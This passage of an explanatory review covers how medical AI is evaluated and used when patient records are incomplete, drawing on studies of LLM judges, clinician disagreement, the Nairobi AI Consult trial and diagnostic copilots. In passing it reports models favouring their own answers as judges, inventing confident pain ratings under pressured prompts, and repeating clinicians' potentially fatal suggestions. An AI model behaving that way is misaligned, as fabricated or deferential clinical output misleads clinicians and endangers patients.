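Adding more LLM judges doesn't guarantee agreement with clinicians either. Four judges unanimously passed 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician failed eight of those. When two of the four votes were enough to pass, the judges passed 16 replies that this clinician failed. The sample is too small to show which rule is best.

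### What the cut left behind

The 50 graded replies came from 33 shortened conversations. Afrasyab checked each one and found that 14 were still answerable after the cut. Seven involved rewriting or administrative tasks, where clinical caution wasn't the right standard, and 24 broke off mid-word.

In one conversation, the shortened message was a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression in a woman who had given birth six weeks earlier, had no thoughts of harm and had good support. GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan and, when used as the judge, rated its own plan overconfident. A doctor would probably want to know whether she was breastfeeding before suggesting a drug, but could write much of the plan without asking.

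Another message, a question about cocaine, stopped mid-word. Gemini 3.5 Flash noted that the question seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and gave a firm warning. Its answer also failed, although Afrasyab concedes that a clinician might accept such a reply. Under the pass-or-fail criterion, a useful warning based on a likely guess gets the same score as a dangerous diagnosis based on a poor one.

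The LLM judges' average pass rate was 21 points above the human majority's on all 50 replies, and 29 points above it on the 28 replies to clinical questions that were missing relevant information. Flawed cuts to the messages therefore don't explain the judges' leniency. But the gap was only four points on the 12 replies to messages that still ended as complete sentences. Those messages are probably closest to real life, where patients usually leave out a fact but finish their sentences.

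The study has several weaknesses. The conversations were the first 50 in the set, each model replied once, and the comparison with humans covers only 50 replies. Afrasyab was one of the three human graders, carried out the audit alone, and founded the company that paid for the study. The paper discloses all of this. The finding that the judges were lenient towards replies the stricter clinician failed doesn't depend on Afrasyab's grades, but the finding that 14 of the 33 prompts were still answerable depends on Afrasyab's judgement alone.

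### When graders disagree

LLM judges do better when they grade answers about medical facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models grade answers to 3,800 questions from a flashcard collection for medical students. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (kappa of 0.69 versus 0.71).

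Even there, four of five models gave their own answers higher grades than models from other families gave them. Graders could abstain when they weren't confident in their judgment. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, while seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of the answers. A model that almost never abstains is a questionable choice for grading whether another model expressed enough uncertainty.

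Clinicians also have trouble with missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, most of whom worked on cases in pairs. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
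| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians seem to agree about as well on replies to unsettled medical questions as on replies to clear ones. They disagree twice as often when the question lacks information, possibly because each imagines a different patient. A separate set of labels showed a smaller difference, with disagreement on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would not remove most of the disagreement.

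### A complete reply is something else

Graders can also confuse the completeness of the patient information with the completeness of the AI's reply. HealthBench uses "completeness" in the second sense. An AI that asks the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever about diarrhoea and recent meals is responding well to incomplete information, but its reply is very incomplete.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could recognise incomplete replies to patients. It defined a reply as incomplete if what it left out could lead to an unsafe decision or delayed care. Apart from one setting with a circular design, the models' AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies, so the models would have saved them almost no work.

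Even when an LLM judge and the clinicians both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 25% of the time and entirely different ones 30% of the time. For one reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The LLM judge instead flagged the lack of a list of symptoms that should make a woman stop and conditions that rule out lifting, such as pre-eclampsia. If developers revised the reply to satisfy the judge, they would still leave out the clinician's warning.

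These figures carry some uncertainty. For the HealthBench part, GPT-4.1 had applied the clinicians' criteria to each reply, so the reference grades were not purely human. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges under test, also decided whether two reasons matched.

A gap in the patient's record often causes a gap in the AI's reply. An AI may omit a dangerous drug interaction because it lacks knowledge of the interaction or because the record doesn't list one of the two drugs. The reply looks the same in both cases, so a grader has to see what information the AI received to tell whether it lacked medical knowledge or failed to ask about the patient's medicines.

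### Graders who know more than the AI

In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how strongly that information affects the criticism. They matched 2,257 health questions with real, anonymised patient records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a summary of the patient's age, conditions and medicines, or with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words. The graders always saw the full record. Clinicians graded a subset of 95, and LLM judges graded everything.

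The table gives the average helpfulness on that subset, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the clinicians' typical complaints.

| Record given to the AI | Clinicians | LLM judges | Typical complaints from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.18 | Generic advice; missed warning signs in the patient's history |
| Summary | 0.53 | 0.85 | Considered only causes related to known conditions |
| Full notes | 0.49 | 0.95 | Missed or misread particular details |

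Without the record, the AI couldn't consider whether one patient's insomnia was caused by a medicine they were taking, and clinicians criticised the omission. With a summary, the AI answered a question about skin redness by discussing only the patient's existing conditions, and a clinician considered this potentially harmful because it ignored other causes. With the full notes, the AI based its post-biopsy advice on a skin biopsy from three years earlier, although the patient had probably had a more recent one.

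Clinicians rated replies based on the summary and the full notes about equally, while the LLM judges preferred those based on the full notes. The study can't show whether the judges noticed useful details that busy clinicians overlooked or rewarded replies for mentioning more of the record. A more complete record also gives an AI more to misread. The LLM judges flagged errors about timing in 5.7% of replies based on full notes, compared with 2.8% of those based on summaries.

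The clinicians' score of 0.13 measures how well a reply served a patient whose record the AI had never seen. This is a fair way to measure the value of a record, as the study set out to do, but not how well the AI used the information it had. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' extra knowledge may have lowered the score. To judge the AI's reliability, a grader would need to ask whether the AI could have learned the missing fact. The AI could have asked the patient with insomnia about medicines, so leaving out that question is a fault, but it couldn't have asked for the result of a test that nobody had done.

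### A procedure for scoring

To establish what was knowable at the time, an evaluator should begin each case by saving the exact text the AI received and listing the facts it could have obtained by asking. The list should exclude facts that emerged only later.

Hospital researchers audit doctors in much the same way. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two physicians who read the records of 347 Swiss patients in chronological order, starting with what was available at admission. They counted an error only if someone had missed an opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis, and they found errors in 52 patients. Reading in order helps, but the judgement was still difficult. The two physicians agreed on 86% of all patients, but the kappa was only 0.43 because most patients plainly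 had no error. They independently agreed on an error in just 18 patients.

At least two clinicians should then label each case as sufficient or insufficient for a named decision, before they see the AI's answer or the final diagnosis. Otherwise, outcome bias could lead them to overrate the information behind a correct answer. Stahlmann and colleagues give the same advice for studies of medical tests. An expert panel deciding who has the disease must not know the result of the test under study, or the test will look too accurate.

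Evaluators should show in the results which cases the clinicians disagreed on. If the two disagreed about ten of the 40 insufficient cases in the opening example, System A would have 30 to 40 unsupported answers. If System B had asked for more information in all ten, it would have 6 to 16 needless abstentions.

Evaluators should test each case in a full version that can be answered and a reduced version that can't. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) shows why both are needed. In one of its tasks, "insufficient information" is the right answer to all 1,500 questions, so a program that always abstained would score 100%. The model Haiku chose that answer 91% of the time with the patient's whole history and 99% with only the latest visit. The longer history may have misled the model, or the shorter one may have made it abstain more readily in general. The task can't distinguish these explanations because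 it has no answerable questions.

When evaluators score the full and reduced versions of a case as a pair, the system passes only if it answers the full version and asks for more information on the reduced one. A system that always answers or always abstains gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

Scoring answers on pairs of cases can still reward the factor coverage bias that Watanabe and colleagues found. Evaluators who use their check, which adds a relevant fact to one case of a pair, need to try it on each case. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning, its error rate fell from 34% to 23% with a fact added to the sufficient case, but rose to 53% with one added to the insufficient case. An evaluator who had added facts only to the sufficient cases would have concluded that more facts improve the model's judgement.

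The evaluator must also check that the removed fact mattered. Machcha and colleagues' annotators judged that some questions could still be answered without the fact that was supposedly most important. When Afrasyab's program removed the patient's description from MedQA exam questions, the four models picked a definite answer 10% to 20% of the time. The result was more extreme on another exam set, MedMCQA, where they did so 86% to 92% of the time, because most MedMCQA questions are short and a reader can answer them without the removed part.

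*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) checked unusually thoroughly whether its transcripts held any clue to the speakers' pain. In the recordings, 51 people read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models had to rate each speaker's pain from a written transcript. A simple statistical program could predict pain somewhat from the sound of the voice (AUROC 0.62) but not from the words (0.49). One weak program's failure can't prove that the words hold no clue, but the sentences were also assigned in random order, which makes a clue very unlikely.

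The same people sometimes stated their pain rating aloud, which gave De and Pavuluri a control with a known answer. The models extracted at least 94% of those ratings, so a general inability to do the task doesn't explain their abstentions on the neutral sentences. Under ordinary instructions, six of the seven models abstained on at least 99% of the neutral sentences. But when the prompt added pressure, for example by insisting that a physician needed a number immediately, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B often invented a rating with high confidence. Evaluators should test more than one wording of the instructions.

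Finally, evaluators should report both kinds of error, each as a share of the cases where it could occur. System B gave unsupported answers in four of the 40 cases with insufficient information and abstained needlessly in six of the 60 with sufficient information, a rate of 10% in each group. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 4% to 23% for unsupported answers and 5% to 20% for needless abstentions.

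With the full table, a hospital can also recalculate the scores for its own patients. If a wrong answer loses one point, System B scores 46 and System A scores 40 on the original cases, 40% of which lack information. If only 10% of a hospital's cases lacked information and both systems performed as before on each type of case, System A would score 70 and System B would score 69.

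## How do clinicians handle AI advice based on an incomplete record?

In a clinic, the doctor or nurse who decides how to use the AI's advice can ask the patient a question the record doesn't answer, phone another hospital for a test result, or notice that the patient looks worse than the notes suggest. But they first have to realise that something is missing, and they usually have only a few minutes.

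### How often records have gaps

Zhou and colleagues built ConfiDx to flag notes with missing evidence. To show how common the problem is, they cite figures of 13.6% for US primary care visits and nearly 48% for psychiatric emergency cases. These figures measure different things, and an AI developer can't use either directly.

The 13.6% comes from *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (2005), in which Peter Smith and colleagues surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 clinics in a Colorado network. The clinicians reported on 1,614 visits in 2003. Laboratory results were missing in 6.1% of visits, letters in 5.4%, scan results in 3.8%, parts of the history or examination in 3.7% and medication details in 3.2%.

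According to the trade publication eWeek, the survey counted only information that was important for the patient's care, was known to exist, and hadn't turned up by the end of the visit, such as a blood result held at another hospital. It didn't count questions that nobody had thought to ask, so the share of visits with any important gap was probably higher than 13.6%.

The clinicians thought the gap was at least somewhat likely to harm the patient in 44% of the affected visits, or about 6% of all visits. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* later cited the survey as showing that missing information "adversely affected patient care in about half of cases". This claim is stronger than the survey's finding, because the clinicians were estimating the risk of harm, not reporting actual harm.

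Records have also changed since 2003. Even then, the odds of missing information were 60% lower for clinicians who said they had full electronic records. *Impact of Information Technology on Information Gaps in Canadian Ambulatory Care Encounters* also found that 25% of physicians without electronic connections reported missing laboratory results, compared with 11% of those with them. But better software can't supply information that clinicians never collected. *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication* found that physicians hadn't collected information about daily habits, such as smoking, in 19% of US primary care visits for colds. It found no significant effect on the diagnosis, which is plausible for a cold.

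The 48% comes from a 2008 study by Szpakowicz and Herd of how well emergency physicians examined patients with psychiatric symptoms. The study was retrospective, and such studies generally depend on what doctors wrote down. The figure also depends on what counts as a sufficient examination. In *Variability in documentation of neurological and psychiatric examinations among emergency department patients*, Mesbah, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 507 psychiatric visits to one US emergency department. Doctors had recorded some general neurological or mental status finding in 94.5% of them, a psychiatric examination in 63.3%, cognition or memory in 7.5%, and reflexes in 1.4%. The share of records that are incomplete therefore ranges from 5.5% to 98.6%, depending on which item a researcher requires.

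Mesbah and colleagues point out that a doctor may have done an examination without recording it, and that there is no consensus on how extensive an examination these patients need. An AI that reads only the record can also lack facts that a survey of missing documents would not count. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, an October 2026 editorial by Štajduhar, gives the example of a patient who has stopped taking a medicine without anyone recording it.

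### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinicians can have an AI check an incomplete record before it affects care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this with a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 15 Penda clinics, in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study compares 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. (These add up to 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849.) The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

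AI Consult ran in the background. Whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sent everything entered so far to the model. The model replied with a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- *Green* meant no concerns, and the clinician saw only a tick.
- *Yellow* meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore.
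- *Red* meant a safety problem. A window opened, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before going on, but could then leave the record unchanged.

Penda chose to have the tool raise a red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It was more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. In early testing, the tool raised red alerts for many missing details that were reasonable to ask about, but recording all of them would have required too much change in how clinicians worked. Penda also stopped the tool from requesting tests that its clinics didn't offer.

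A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how often they found a clinically meaningful error during the main period, March and April 2025. The relative reductions are from the paper, and the error rates are calculated from its other figures.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
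|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

After Korom and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction in history errors was 25%, and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

The reviewers could also mark the main diagnosis as too specific for the documentation and tests to support. The instructions give the example of a clinician writing "allergic rhinitis" for a patient who clearly has an inflamed nose but whose record doesn't show that an allergy caused it. A reviewer could object to this unsupported answer in the clinician's own notes without knowing whether the patient really had an allergy. The form also had an option for a diagnosis broader than the evidence justified. No type of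 fault on the form was more common with AI Consult than without it.

### Better notes or better care?

The reviewers saw only the patients' records. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer may count an error in the history. If AI Consult then prompts the clinician to type "no allergies", the error disappears, although the patient's care hasn't changed. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

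Ratings by language models suggest that this accounts for some of the improvement in history-taking. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3 repeat the physicians' reviews. Both models found a 46% reduction in history errors, compared with the physicians' 32%. But for diagnostic errors, the models found reductions of 19% and 16%, close to the physicians' 16%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who write for one language model may produce notes that other language models rate highly.

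Better documentation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, and a longer note doesn't change whether a drug was appropriate, though it might persuade a reviewer that the drug was justified.

Patients' reports don't settle the question. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients had outcome data, and the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

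AI Consult could flag an empty field, but not a symptom that nobody had mentioned. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and in three of those cases the tool couldn't have changed the outcome, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

A green tick didn't mean the record was adequate either. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the tool's last response to that part. It includes visits in which the tool ran without showing clinicians its responses.

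| Last response | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colours matched the reviewers' judgement fairly well for history, diagnosis and treatment, although a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. But for tests, the reviewers found about as many errors after a green response as after a red one, so the tool apparently couldn't identify which patients lacked an important test.

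### Can clinicians tell good advice from bad?

AI Consult commented on decisions that clinicians had already made. Other systems suggest the diagnosis themselves, and the clinician has to judge whether it is sound.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Ten of the studies measured the effect of wrong advice, and in nine of them it lowered clinicians' performance. Clinicians generally agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and experts resisted it better than novices, but individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell wrong advice from right.

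Adding explanations didn't consistently help. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they made its answer more convincing. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for *appropriate trust*, where clinicians accept advice only when it deserves it, instead of just increasing trust.

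The review has limited bearing on an AI chatbot that reads patient notes. Twenty-nine of the 45 studies used images or video, only three used large language models, and only two took place in real clinics. The completeness of the patient's record isn't among the factors it reports.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a language model in a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with deliberately difficult illnesses. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After statistical adjustment, their submissions included the correct diagnosis 75% of the time with the assistant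 and 62% without it.

The assistant also ran unseen in the other 120 consultations, which let the researchers measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without its influence. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Many of the shared mistakes would therefore have happened anyway, probably because the same symptoms misled both. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so the study can't show whether seeing the wrong suggestion made doctors more likely to adopt it.

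In an exploratory analysis, the assistant appeared to help most with the hardest cases and do slight harm with the easiest. Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers defined hard cases as those in which the unassisted doctors had done badly. A case where those doctors were merely unlucky would count as hard and make the assistant look better. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

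Clinicians can also influence the AI's advice, because a record usually contains the doctor's opinions as well as facts about the patient. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. They presented each case first on its own and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, without changing the facts about the patient. They told the models to do their own analysis.

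When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20 percentage points more often than they had alone, though some of that gain must come from copying the list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5 points less often on average than they had alone. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult and the Spanish assistant. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

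A doctor who types "probably a urinary infection" into the notes and then sees the AI suggest a urinary infection may take this as a second opinion, even though the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own guess. This could be especially misleading if the notes contain little else, though Lopez and colleagues didn't test whether sparse records make the effect stronger. In their tests, telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading opinions. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%, averaged over all the models.

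### Which studies varied the record?

None of these studies directly tests how clinicians respond when an AI's advice comes from an incomplete record. The table shows what each one varied.

| Study | What differed between the groups or conditions | Did researchers vary the record's completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Whether clinicians saw AI Consult | No, although the tool prompted them to fill gaps |
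| Cusacovich and colleagues | Whether doctors saw the assistant | No, each doctor's questions decided what it heard |
| Lopez and colleagues | The clinician's opinion given to the AI | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether evidence was hidden, and whether experts saw ConfiDx's output | Yes |

Sayres and colleagues also varied completeness by giving an AI three versions of each patient's record. But the clinicians in their study only graded the AI's replies and didn't have to make any decisions for a patient.

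The ConfiDx experiment comes closest to a direct test. Experts reconsidered 200 notes after seeing the model's output, which helped them notice missing evidence but hardly improved their diagnoses.

This is surprising given the figures Zhou and colleagues report. The experts' first diagnosis was right for 162 notes and wrong for 38. ConfiDx disagreed with 14 of the right diagnoses and 28 of the wrong ones, so the expert was wrong in two-thirds of the disagreements. That should have been a useful warning. The experts may have ignored it, or ConfiDx's alternative may often have been wrong as well. ConfiDx also gave a diagnosis and an explanation along with its comment on missing evidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that comment.

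A direct experiment would show clinicians the same advice with and without a notice about missing data, for patients with sufficient and insufficient records. A good notice would lead clinicians to look for the missing data only when it mattered. No study described here ran this experiment, and none of the factors in Jackson and colleagues' review corresponds to such a notice. The evidence for the designs below is therefore mostly indirect.

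### Four ways to show a gap

The simplest design lists the inputs the AI used. A doctor who knows that a patient had a scan yesterday can see that the AI never received the result. The list is easy to build and doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, but the doctor has to compare it with what they know and decide whether each gap matters.

In September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended something similar in its guidance on clinical decision support software. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance advises developers to help clinicians do this by showing what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted input values. A list of empty fields would seem to satisfy that wording, even if the doctor couldn't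 tell which of them affected the advice. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should check the newer version.

A second design tells the doctor which missing fact could change the advice, and how it would change it. Vera Zúñiga's program did this for risk scores by requesting only facts that could move the patient into another risk category. For an open diagnosis, a language model has to guess which fact is decisive, and it may name the wrong one. Even so, a doctor can check a specific claim such as "a positive pregnancy test would change this advice" much faster than a list of 30 empty fields.

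The third design lowers the AI's confidence, and the fourth withholds its output. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in India that may use both. The trial's software will estimate the risk that patients return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of heart bypass surgery. If a critical fact is missing, the software will issue an "incomplete data advisory", lower its confidence and prompt a clinician to review the case, rather than estimate the missing fact. One critical fact is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

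The protocol is unclear about whether the nurse will still see a risk score. One passage describes a prediction with lowered confidence, but another says the team will use the AI's estimates only if the data meet the quality criteria. This matters because a nurse may act on a score even if a warning appears beside it.

Lowering confidence also does little to help the nurse decide what to do. Suppose a patient's risk of returning to hospital is 8% if his ejection fraction is normal and 25% if it is low. Four in five patients like him have a normal one, so without the measurement his risk is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 25%, or 11.4%. The hospital arranges an early appointment for anyone with a risk of at least 15%. If the AI reports "11%, low confidence", the nurse will probably do nothing. If it reports "8% or 25%, depending on the ejection fraction", she will know to find the measurement before deciding.

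The same protocol handles one kind of gap, missing symptom reports, more actively. Patients report their symptoms to a chatbot every day after leaving hospital. If a patient doesn't reply for more than 48 hours, the system sends reminders, and after 72 hours a nurse phones. This seems wise, since a patient who stops replying may have lost interest or may be too ill to use a phone. Three days could still be a long time for someone with a serious complication.

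The trial will compare the whole programme with standard care in about 800 patients, and the researchers expect to publish in early 2028. Even a good result won't show whether the advisory itself helped, because the patients who get it will also get heart monitoring and regular contact with nurses.

### Too many warnings

Almost every record has some blank fields, so a system that warned about all of them would interrupt clinicians constantly. Clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts begin to ignore the important ones, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Penda saw this in testing whenever it made AI Consult too sensitive.

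Choosing which gaps to mention can reduce interruptions without losing accuracy. Vera Zúñiga's program, for example, asked roughly half as many questions and was no less accurate. The reduction could be larger in a clinic where most records are already sufficient, because fewer gaps would need a question.

Timing also affects how clinicians handle the advice. Penda first considered running the tool only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. An earlier version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. In another version, acknowledging one red alert could immediately trigger the next.

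Clinicians may not act on a good warning. In the first weeks of the Nairobi study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who saw no alerts. Some alerts had arrived late because the system was slow. Penda made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the staff, and told clinicians how their performance compared with others'. The share then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group without alerts. A hospital that installed the same software without the coaching might get much less benefit.

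The extra attention also made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Three more minutes may be worthwhile to avoid a wrong prescription, but they make other patients wait longer when the waiting room is full. This is another reason to interrupt clinicians only for gaps that could change what happens to the patient.

### Reviewing one recommendation

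This invented case shows how a clinician might check a piece of AI advice. A 29-year-old woman comes to a clinic with lower abdominal pain and burning when she urinates. The AI's output is: "Urinary tract infection, 85% confidence. Prescribe an antibiotic and send her home."

The clinician first checks what the AI received. The input included the patient's age, her two symptoms, a normal temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and a urine test strip showing white blood cells, which often indicate infection. It also included the clinician's own note, "likely urinary infection". Because that note may have influenced the AI's answer, its agreement is weaker support than it looks. Running the AI again without the note would give a more independent opinion.

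Next, the clinician looks at the blanks and asks what each one could change.

| Missing from the record | What it could change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy test | Whether she can safely go home, and which antibiotic she can take | A few minutes |
| Examination of the abdomen | The diagnosis, if she has marked tenderness on one side | A few minutes |
| Drug allergies | Which antibiotic she can take | One question |
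| Urine culture | Which antibiotic works best | A day or more |
| Family history of diabetes | Nothing today | One question |

The pregnancy test could reverse the advice. If she is pregnant, the pain could come from an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Busy staff also often leave pregnancy status out of the record. In *Emergency Medical Evaluation of Psychiatric Patients*, a 1994 study, triage staff failed to record blood pressure in 0.7% of cases and the last menstrual period in 48%.

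A clinician couldn't tell from the AI's confidence how much a pregnancy test matters. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 women with these findings have a urinary infection, so the AI's 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Thirty of the 1,000 are pregnant, and of those, 20 have a urinary infection, five have an ectopic pregnancy and five have something else. For the 97% of women who test negative, the chance of a urinary infection is 830 out of 970, or 86%, so the test moves the AI's confidence by only one point. For the other 30, the test raises the chance of an ectopic pregnancy from 0.5% to 17%, and they need an urgent scan instead of being sent home.

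The clinician must then decide whether waiting is safe. This woman is stable, and the laboratory can test the urine she has already given, so she should stay until the result arrives. The clinician can examine her abdomen and ask about allergies in the meantime. If the test is negative and the examination is reassuring, she can start the antibiotic without waiting for the urine culture, and the clinic can phone her if the culture shows she needs a different one. The clinician should also record the negative test so that it isn't missing when another person or program reads the notes.

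If she were faint, with a racing pulse and very low blood pressure, even a few minutes could be too long to wait. The clinician should then arrange emergency transfer to a hospital at once and do the pregnancy test while the ambulance is on its way.
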